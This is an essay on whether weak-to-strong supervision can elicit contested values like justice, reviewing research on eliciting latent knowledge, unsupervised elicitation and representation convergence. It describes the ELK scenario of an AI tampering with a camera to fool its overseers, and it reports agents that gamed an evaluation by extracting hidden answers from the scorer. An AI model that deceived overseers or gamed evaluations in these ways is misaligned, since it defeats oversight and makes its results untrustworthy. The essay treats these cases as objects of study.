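# Can weak supervision elicit contested values the way it elicits factual truth?

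## The question and the ideas it rests on

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels from a supervisor less capable than the model, so that some of the labels are wrong. The model often ends up better than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found this with large language models supervised by much smaller ones, and researchers now call the effect by the paper's title. The usual explanation is that the stronger model already has the right answers in some form, and the labels only indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. This is easy to believe when the task is to sort true statements from false ones, but it is less clear what it would mean when the task is to sort just arrangements from unjust ones, because informed people disagree about what justice requires even after they have settled the facts.

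### What training puts into a model

A language model gets most of its abilities in pretraining. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Over a very large body of text, the model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and the ways people argue, because these all help with prediction. Nobody marks which sentences are true, so if the most plausible continuation of a passage is a popular misconception, the model will produce it.

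Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the output the trainer wants. A label can be a single word such as "true", a complete answer, or a human rater's choice between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these choices. Developers train one model to predict which answers raters will choose, then train the language model to give answers that the first model predicts they will prefer.

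Between input and output, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A pattern in them may track a feature of the input, such as its language or whether a sum in it is right. Such a pattern is called a latent, and the model's output may not reveal it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by predicting what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picking the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the model must compute somewhere that the tampering takes place, even though the video it outputs shows a diamond on a pedestal.

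*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a second sense, calling a variable latent when the person asking about it cannot observe it. Its example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the sense that matters for weak supervision, the latent would be the astronomers' estimate of where the planet was, which was about one degree out. Getting a model to report a latent in this sense therefore yields the model's best guess, which may be wrong. Astronomers could correct their guess about Neptune with a telescope, but it is hard to think of an instrument that would do the same for a guess about justice, since two people can watch the same trial, agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether the sentence was just.

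### Eliciting and teaching

Elicitation gets a model to use what it already represents, while teaching gives it something it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates elicitation with the question "What is 2 + 2?". A pretrained model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct in some sense. One example labeled "4" may be enough to show that the task calls for the total, because the label only has to select among a few things the model can already do. The model can then add numbers that appear in no label.

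By contrast, a learner that knows no arithmetic has to memorise all hundred sums of two single digits. If examples arrive at random, it needs an average of about 520 to see every sum at least once, according to the coupon-collector formula, which Donoway and colleagues use to model teaching. If a label is wrong, the learner memorises the wrong answer, because it has nothing to check the label against.

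Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, put the distinction in mathematical form. Write $p_0(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the pretrained model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $R(x,y)$ for the reward that training attaches to that response, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drifting away from the pretrained model. The optimum of such training is

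$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training of this kind multiplies the probability that the pretrained model already gives each response. Suppose the model gives a good response 1 per cent of the time and a bad one 99 per cent. The good response overtakes the bad one once its advantage in reward exceeds about $4.6\beta$, so a rare ability can become the usual behaviour quite suddenly. A response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real language models give almost every string of words a probability slightly above zero, so Li and Liu consider what a model can produce within a realistic budget of sampling and search. They call training elicitation when it makes those responses more frequent, and creation, their word for teaching, when it expands what the model can produce within that budget.

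Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may start from the same score, and both may improve with more labels. A rise in accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that the model already had the answer.

Elicitation explains how a student could surpass its teacher. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post with nearly the same title as Burns and colleagues' paper, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader considers only grammatical sentences, and most of the typos are ungrammatical, so the reader learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But the post adds that a student strong enough to model the typos will learn them too, given enough pages to study.

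### Why supervisors fall behind, and where values come in

Human feedback works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater who cannot follow the code cannot reliably judge whether it is safe or does what the user asked. As models become more capable, raters can judge a smaller share of their work, and developers depend more on the models generalizing correctly from incomplete or mistaken labels. Burns and colleagues were hopeful because they thought the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

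They applied this to "alignment-relevant tasks" in general, alignment being the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or in keeping with human values. Christiano and colleagues were more careful about scope, describing the facts they want from the vault's model as objective properties of the outside world and not "philosophically fraught". ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions to the same problem, likewise restricts it to "straightforward" questions that have an unambiguous right answer which the model knows. These include whether a camera is working but not obviously whether a tax is fair, so a solution to ARC's problem could be complete without addressing fairness.

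Work on values has tended to avoid the difficulty. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. But a rater's preference for one answer over another doesn't show which account of fairness, if any, led to the choice. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people disagree, within cultures as well as between them, about which values should govern their common life, and it treats preferences as evidence about alignment but not as its final standard. Justice is an example of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, meaning that its users permanently and reasonably dispute its proper use. They share the concept but hold different conceptions of it, such as "to each according to need" and "to each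 according to contribution".

### The argument

The case against eliciting such values with weak labels has four steps:

1. Weak supervision produces a model better than its supervisor only where the strong model already has a suitable latent.
2. For factual truth there is such a latent, and independently trained models converge on it.
3. For contested values there is none.
4. So weak supervision cannot elicit contested values as it elicits truth.

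Premises 1 and 3 together imply that a model trained with weak supervision on contested values will not outperform its supervisor. Premise 2 adds the contrast with factual truth.

Theory gives premise 1 some support. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, prove that a weaker model's feedback can improve a pretrained model by eliciting knowledge the pretrained model already has. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a small artificial network. Pretraining has given their strong model a subspace of $s$ dimensions, within an input space of $d$ dimensions, that contains the direction relevant to the task, but not the direction itself. They prove that training on the weak model's outputs then finds the direction in a number of steps that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and, apart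 from logarithmic factors, does not depend on $d$.

These results concern what is sufficient, however, and the "only" in premise 1 makes it a claim about what is necessary. Awano and Suzuki mention an earlier analysis, by Oh and colleagues, of a strong network with no pretrained knowledge. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* also allows that the architecture of today's language models may favour good generalizations that the pretraining text never contained. If a student can do better than its teacher merely because its design makes the teacher's errors hard to copy, then a latent is one of several routes to that result.

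### What "a suitable latent" may mean

The phrase conflates three conditions. A latent is *present* if the model's activations encode it, whether or not the output depends on it. Researchers test for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. A latent is *convergent* if independently trained models all form it because the subject matter favours it. It is *salient* if the model readily uses it to fit a given set of labels. Salience is the least settled of the three, and Burns and colleagues list how to define it well among their open questions.

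The vault is an example of a latent that is present without being salient. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter" to the model and training it on questions easy enough for people to answer with confidence. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates what the model has computed about the diamond into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person who watched the video would believe. Both give the same answers to easy questions, so training on those questions can't distinguish between them, even if every label is right. Friedl and colleagues have since proved more generally that no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest model, even with perfect feedback. How often training produces the translator anyway is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

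In addition, the correct total is a latent that should be convergent but may not be salient. Any model that reads enough text containing sums benefits from representing the correct total, so separately trained models should all do so. Suppose the supervisor always forgets to carry from the units column, and so labels 27 + 15 as 32. Of the hundred possible pairs of final digits, 55 need no carrying, so if all pairs are equally common, 55 per cent of the labels are right. A model that has also read many schoolchildren's mistakes may represent "the total without the carry", and that latent fits every label. If the supervisor made the same number of errors at random, the correct total would fit the labels best. How often a supervisor is wrong can therefore matter less than whether the errors follow a pattern that the model already represents.

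A latent can also be salient without being convergent. A model trained largely on one constitutional court's judgments would probably form a latent for what that court treats as fair. A law student's imperfect labels might pick out this latent so well that the model predicted the court's rulings better than the student could. A model trained on another country's judgments would form a different latent. The first model could therefore beat its weak supervisor on a question of fairness without the two models converging.

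That last case creates a difficulty for the argument. Premise 1 seems to need a latent that is present and salient in the model, and the mechanism doesn't require other models to have it too. Premise 3 is most plausible as a denial of convergence, because models are trained on an enormous amount of text about justice and probably represent what a utilitarian or a libertarian would say about a case. If premise 1 is about presence and salience while premise 3 is about convergence, step 4 does not follow.

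A defender of the argument has two replies. The first is that no single conception of justice is salient enough for ordinary labels to distinguish it from its rivals. The second relies on the words "as it elicits truth". Someone who labels statements as true or false does not have to decide whose truth the model should learn, but someone who labels arrangements as just must in effect decide whose conception of justice it should learn. The second reply seems to me to support a narrower conclusion, that weak labels can elicit a conception of justice but someone still has to choose which one.

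Premise 1 would fail if a strong model surpassed its supervisor on a task for which it had formed no relevant latent before receiving the labels. Premise 2 would fail if capable models trained separately told true statements from false ones using variables that do not correspond to one another, or had no general variable for truth. Premise 3 would fail if such models shared a latent for a contested value and weak labels could pick it out. This seems most likely for thick concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and judge an act.

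## How a strong model can outdo its weak supervisor

Under Premise 1, a student surpasses its supervisor only where it already has a suitable latent. Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 and others have since repeated with newer models. No broadly superhuman model existed for people to supervise, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

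### The design

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with trusted answers in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half. The supervisor's answers to the second half, mistakes included, became the weak labels. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels without showing it the trusted answers. They trained another copy of the large model on the trusted answers instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

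The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

In a side experiment on classifying photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent and the ceiling 74.9 per cent. The student closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, so the PGR was about 0.42. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as the trusted answers.

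All three scores depend on an answer key. For questions about which tax systems are just, someone would have to write the key, and the PGR would measure how closely the student's answers matched that person's opinions.

### Language tasks, chess and preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

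For the first group of tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 standard language datasets into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as reading comprehension, science and, in four datasets, morality. Students almost always beat their supervisors. Even with a tiny supervisor, the student recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40 per cent when the student was only somewhat larger than its supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. A chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, did better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. Chaining helped only a little on the language tasks.

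The third task came from the development of ChatGPT. Given a conversation and two possible replies, the model had to predict which reply a human rater had preferred. Students recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when student and supervisor were close in size. Chains of models did not help. This result bears most directly on values, because only this task of the three was scored entirely against people's preferences.

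### Why the student does not copy every mistake

Fine-tuning pushes the student to match the weak labels. With unlimited data it would match all of them, including the errors, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

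Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put the problem in mathematical form. Let $d(F,G)$ measure how far apart the predictions of $F$ and $G$ are on average, and let $F^*$ be the correct answers, $F_w$ the weak supervisor and $F_{sw}$ the student. They prove that for some positive constant $C$,

$$d(F^*,F_{sw}) \;\geq\; d(F^*,F_w) - C\sqrt{d(F_w,F_{sw})}.$$

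The left side is the student's error. It can fall below the supervisor's error only to the extent that the two models disagree, and ordinary fine-tuning reduces that disagreement.

In practice, students copy their supervisors' errors less than one might expect. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with these errors less often than smaller students did, although a larger model has more capacity to fit them. They suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model.

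How far this protects the student depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's activations for science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly and was hardly more accurate. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping the error rate the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every question as an opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002.

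The test with random errors is a problem for the "only" in premise 1, because a learner can average out random mistakes without any relevant latent. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random, and a learner that only memorises single-digit sums sees each sum five times and keeps the majority answer. It will get fewer than one sum in a hundred wrong, while its supervisor gets ten in a hundred wrong. So premise 1 is plausible only for systematic errors, which repetition reinforces. This restriction barely weakens the argument about values, because although a rater's slips of attention may be random, people who disagree about justice tend to disagree in the same direction from one case to the next.

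### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying with what they call an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Theirs compares the student's prediction $f(x)$ with a blend of two targets:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x)\big).$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between a prediction and a target, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises early in training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training would pull the student's prediction down toward 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target becomes $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training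 raises the prediction slightly instead.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, which have less knowledge of their own to draw on. The method also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be positive. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half were, and set the rounding threshold to match. For a contested question such as whether existing social arrangements are just, nobody knows what that share should be.

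The confidence loss helps only if the student's own prediction is better than the label. For a large pretrained model, this is usually true on factual questions. But on a contested question, the student's prediction reflects whichever conception of the value pretraining made most salient, and the loss would reinforce that conception even if the supervisor meant a different one.

### Measuring salience

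Burns and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether the students were using what they already knew. In one, they gave a model five examples with trusted answers in its prompt, without any fine-tuning. For the largest models, this rivalled full fine-tuning on many of the language tasks. Five examples can teach very little about science or reading comprehension, so this is better evidence of elicitation than a rise in accuracy would be.

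Another experiment used linear probes, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of the model's final activations. A probe trained on trusted answers reached 72 per cent accuracy on the pretrained model, averaged over a subset of the language tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model on trusted answers reached 82 per cent. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on trusted answers, the probe reached 78 per cent. The flawed labels had apparently made the correct answer easier to read from the activations. But the probe itself needed trusted answers, so the result does not show that the student's output made full use of this information.

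In a third experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to raise salience directly, using the ChatGPT preference data. Before showing the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including replies that raters had disliked, but left out the raters' choices. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when measured against a ceiling given the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, close to the results for language and chess.

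### Why preferences were harder

Low salience therefore explains part of the poor result on preferences. But people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the student may also have learned from the extra text what a good reply looks like. Burns and colleagues left open what explains the rest of the difference between the language tasks and the preference data.

The structure of the supervisor's errors may also matter. Burns and colleagues found copying on the preference data, but stopping training at the best moment recovered only about 5 points there. On the language tasks, they also tested artificial errors, varying the pattern while holding the error rate fixed. These experiments showed that the pattern can change the outcome greatly, but could not show which pattern the preference supervisors produced.

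Nobody tested whether disagreement among the raters caused the low PGR. Purely random disagreement would not lower PGR by itself. Suppose that a random fifth of the test answers are the reverse of the rater's real preference. Models that would otherwise score 60, 75 and 90 per cent would then score 56, 65 and 74. All the scores move toward 50, but the PGR is still one half.

Disagreement can also be patterned. Some raters may reward brevity and others thoroughness, or all of them may follow house rules that pretraining would not lead a model to follow by default. The ceiling model is trained on the raters' actual choices and can learn such rules. The student is trained only on labels from a small model that has learned them badly, and if it falls back on its own standard for a good reply, it loses accuracy wherever that standard differs from the raters'. A low PGR would then mean that weak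 supervision had elicited a different standard from the raters', rather than failed to elicit one. Separating these two failures would require data in which several raters judge the same replies, so that researchers could score the student against each rater's standard.

### Labels as evidence of what the supervisor meant

EleutherAI, an open-source research group, repeated the basic experiment, using a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On four other datasets, every model was already almost perfect. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, a result too weak to rule out chance, and none of the other modifications helped consistently.

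EleutherAI also suggested a Bayesian way to think about salience. In Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis starts with a prior probability, which evidence raises or lowers. The supervisor's heuristics fit the weak labels better than the truth does, so the labels are evidence for the heuristics. But the truth has a much higher prior in the student, so it can remain the more probable hypothesis when evidence is limited.

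If fine-tuning followed Bayes's rule, a student would need a very strong prior in favour of the truth to outdo its supervisor. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong and that the supervisor's heuristics predict every label, including the wrong ones. Each label then multiplies the odds in favour of the heuristics by about 1.4 on average. A student that began with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth would switch to the heuristics after about 43 labels. Students in these experiments typically see thousands of labels and still do better than their supervisors. Either the exact pattern of a small model's errors has a tiny prior probability, or fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes's rule.

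Somerstep and colleagues build a full theory on a similar idea. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, each with its own way of answering:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, P(y \mid x, k).$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how readily the model uses concept $k$. The supervisor's demonstrations are meant to teach one concept, $k^*$, but they are imperfect. In the running example, the concept is talking like a pirate. A small model is asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answers like a pirate but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The student should learn the pirate voice from this answer but not the factual error.

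Ordinary fine-tuning handles this badly. After training on the small model's replies, GPT-3.5 responded to a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" by greeting its hearties and promising to come up with some, without giving any. Somerstep and colleagues instead put weakly labeled examples in the prompt of the untouched strong model, let it infer the concept, and asked it to answer the training questions again. They then trained the student on these new answers. In their theory, the extra error from inferring the wrong concept is at most proportional to

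$$\sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-n\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $\rho$ is smaller for worse supervisors. If a rival concept starts with a thousand times the weight of the intended one, it takes about $6.9/\rho$ examples to cancel that advantage. If the intended concept has no weight at all, no number of examples will do. This is premise 1 in a precise form, with salience as $\alpha_{k^*}$.

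The proof assumes that the supervisor's errors do not lean toward any of the rival concepts. This is reasonable for a small model that gets film casts wrong while talking like a pirate, but less so for someone who believes in rewarding contribution and tries to label cases according to need. That person's mistakes will probably lean toward contribution, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that more examples lead to the intended concept.

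The experiments also show that relying on the student's prior can weaken what the supervisor is meant to teach. Somerstep and colleagues could not apply the confidence loss to OpenAI's models, so they approximated it by training on the student's own answers alongside the supervisor's. In one comparison, with GPT-4o-mini as the student, this scored 7.9 out of ten for content but only 2.4 for style, while their own method scored 7.3 and 8.0. The approximation preserved the facts but lost most of the pirate style.

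Somerstep and colleagues add that a student should beat both its supervisor and the same strong model without weak supervision. Otherwise, the labels have contributed nothing. Burns and colleagues make this comparison for some tasks, and in chess they found that a few students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

### Elicitation without labels

If the labels only indicate what a model already represents, it might be possible to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It begins with a list of unlabeled claims, such as that a certain solution to a maths problem is correct, and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to the pretrained model. The score of a labeled set $D$ is

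$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

To compute the first term, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden one. The total across all labels is high when they appear to follow a single rule that the model recognizes. The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled correct. Without this term, labeling every claim "true" could score very well. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the earlier formulas.

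There are too many possible labelings to try them all, so the program starts from about eight random labels and improves the set step by step. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labeled claims, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score, and it keeps one that lowers the score by $\delta$ with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ declines as the search goes on. The program is therefore more likely to accept a lower score early on, which lets it recover from a bad start. Accuracy fell only moderately even when all the initial labels were wrong.

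Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on labels from outside:

| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (trusted answers) |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (trusted answers) |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters) |
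| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (trusted answers) |

On the last task human annotators scored only 60 per cent, so the method had elicited an ability that people could not have supervised well. The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because its answer key is the majority view of four raters, while the human training labels came from one rater per item. ICM predicted the majority view slightly better than training on individual raters' labels did, but still disagreed with it about a third of the time.

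Wen and colleagues also built a task to defeat their method, ICM. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model can certainly detect the word "sun", but nothing made it salient as a standard of quality. A few dozen labels from the sun-lover would probably have done so, since labels can pick out a preference that coherence alone would never find.

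ICM still needs some guidance, because its prompts name the concept. Its designers know what they are asking for when they write "more helpful and harmless", and the model relies on whatever it associates with those words. If the prompt said "more just", the search would settle on labels that are mutually consistent under some reading of "just", but the method cannot check whether its user meant that reading.

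Theory points to the same dependence. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyze a close relative of ICM and conclude that the missing supervision comes from the pretrained model's prior. Their guarantee is best when the prior closely approximates the process that produced the right answers. Arithmetic has one such process, but the model's training text about justice came from people applying rival conceptions of it, so a good approximation to that text would contain all of them.

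### Newer methods and an automated search

By 2026 there were many proposals for improving on plain weak labels, but *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between weakly supervised students and students trained on trusted answers. It proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

The largest reported gain came from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing.

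Weak supervision on preference data is therefore not limited to a PGR of 10 or 20 per cent. One of the agents' methods scored 0.78. It prompts the pretrained student to choose between the replies, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each kind of example, and uses Bayes's rule to combine the student's preferences with the supervisor's labels, so that the student's prior determines the result where the supervisor seems unreliable.

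The 0.97 may be inflated, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. These scores let the answer key influence their choice of method, even though they never saw it directly. Some agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction and watching the score, though the researchers caught and disqualified such entries. The best method carried over to new subjects, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding.

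When the researchers tried the 0.78 method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with data of the kind Anthropic uses in production, accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The pretrained model's own preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the labels, so the method failed, as we would expect from premise 1. The researchers suspect that the way they elicited those preferences was too simple.

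An automated search of this kind also needs a score to improve, such as how well a method recovers an answer key for helpfulness. If the answer key were for justice, the agents would search just as hard for methods that recover the views of whoever wrote it.

### Small models are not people

Burns and colleagues concede two ways in which their experiments may be too optimistic about human supervision. The first is that human errors may be much easier for a pretrained model to imitate than a small model's errors, because the pretrained model has read an enormous amount of human writing and very little output from the particular small model that supervises it. When they included the supervisor's verdict in each question, almost all of the improvement disappeared, which suggests how harmful easy imitation could be.

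The second is that the student had probably already read many of the test questions, or others like them, in its pretraining text, along with good human answers. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge might not appear in any text, which could make it harder to elicit. The experiment on photographs is somewhat reassuring, because those students had learned from images without category labels and still recovered about half of the gap.

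For contested values, the second concern is less pressing than the first. Most of what a language model represents about justice comes from what people have written, so its training text contains many human answers. The difficulty is in saying what the student should produce instead of a prediction of human opinion. If a student disagrees with its supervisor about whether a tax is fair, it may have corrected a mistake or adopted a different conception of fairness.

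## Whether models share an internal representation of factual truth

Premise 2 holds that factual truth has a suitable latent and that independently trained models converge on it. This conflates two claims. The first claim is that models represent the same facts, such as that Paris is in France and that 37 + 15 is 52. The second is that they share a general variable for truth, a pattern in the activations that takes one value for both of those statements and another for "Paris is in Spain" and "37 + 15 = 42". A model could represent the facts without having this variable. Weak supervision on true-or-false questions depends on the variable, because the labels consist only of the words "true" and "false". Training on statements about cities can improve answers about sums only if something in the model connects the two.

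### Why models of one world might agree

All models learn from data about the same world. If two observations have a common cause, any model that has to predict one from the other benefits from estimating that cause. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which a latent variable in one model is guaranteed to correspond to something in another model.

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be observable variables. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires the observables to be independent of one another given $\Lambda$:

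$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_j P(X_j \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires each observable to determine $\Lambda$ by itself:

$$\Lambda = f_j(X_j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell relax redundancy to $H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \varepsilon$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after observing $X_j$. They allow a similar small error in mediation.

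Suppose two newspapers report the same football match, and the reports have nothing in common except the final score. A reader can learn the score from either report, so redundancy holds. A reader who knows the score can't use the misprints in one paper to predict those in the other, so mediation holds too. The score is therefore a natural latent over the two reports. If both papers also named the scorers, the score alone would no longer mediate, and the natural latent would have to include the names.

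The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables. Each has a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the observables. Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural, meaning that it can also be computed from either observable alone (the redundancy condition). This condition is sufficient because Bob's latent must determine any information that both observables contain, including Alice's latent. It is necessary because Bob could use the whole of either observable as his latent, since that also accounts for all the dependence, and Alice's latent would then have to be a function of that observable.

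The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in one batch nearly always does so in the other, unless the coin is close to fair. After seeing one batch, the average remaining uncertainty about the majority side in the other is 0.058 bits. It follows that the coin's bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit of uncertainty for a fair coin toss.

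The theorem applies only if natural latents exist, which they do not always, and if the two agents make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observables. It does not prove that trained models will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between the observables, and a system with limited capacity benefits from small variables. Even then, the agents would have to work out which words refer to which latents. The undated note *Convergence of abstractions* observes that people share abstractions such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about how "freedom" applies to a given scenario.

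Truth is less obviously a natural latent over anything than a football score is, because it is a property of statements in general rather than a fact about one match. The best candidate is probably the accuracy of a text. Each sentence in a careful reference work suggests that the author is reliable, and a model that represents this can better predict the next sentence. But what a reliable author would write is not quite the same as what is true.

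### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It suggests three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend to favour simple solutions.

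They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. It represents each observation $x$ as a list of numbers $f(x)$, and at the optimum the similarity between two such lists is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one caption, images occur together with the same probabilities as their captions. A model of images and a model of text will then arrive at the same similarities. Colors give a real example, since the colors that often occur together in photographs and the color words that often occur together in text yield roughly the same arrangement, which also resembles human perception.

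The main measurement uses pairs of images and captions. For each pair, it compares the images that a vision model places nearest to the image with the captions that a language model places nearest to the caption, and scores how much the two sets overlap. Huh and colleagues found more overlap with vision models for more capable language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether this indicated strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

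Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a model, even for unrelated representations. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which captions went with which images and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the trend toward convergence in the overall geometry largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

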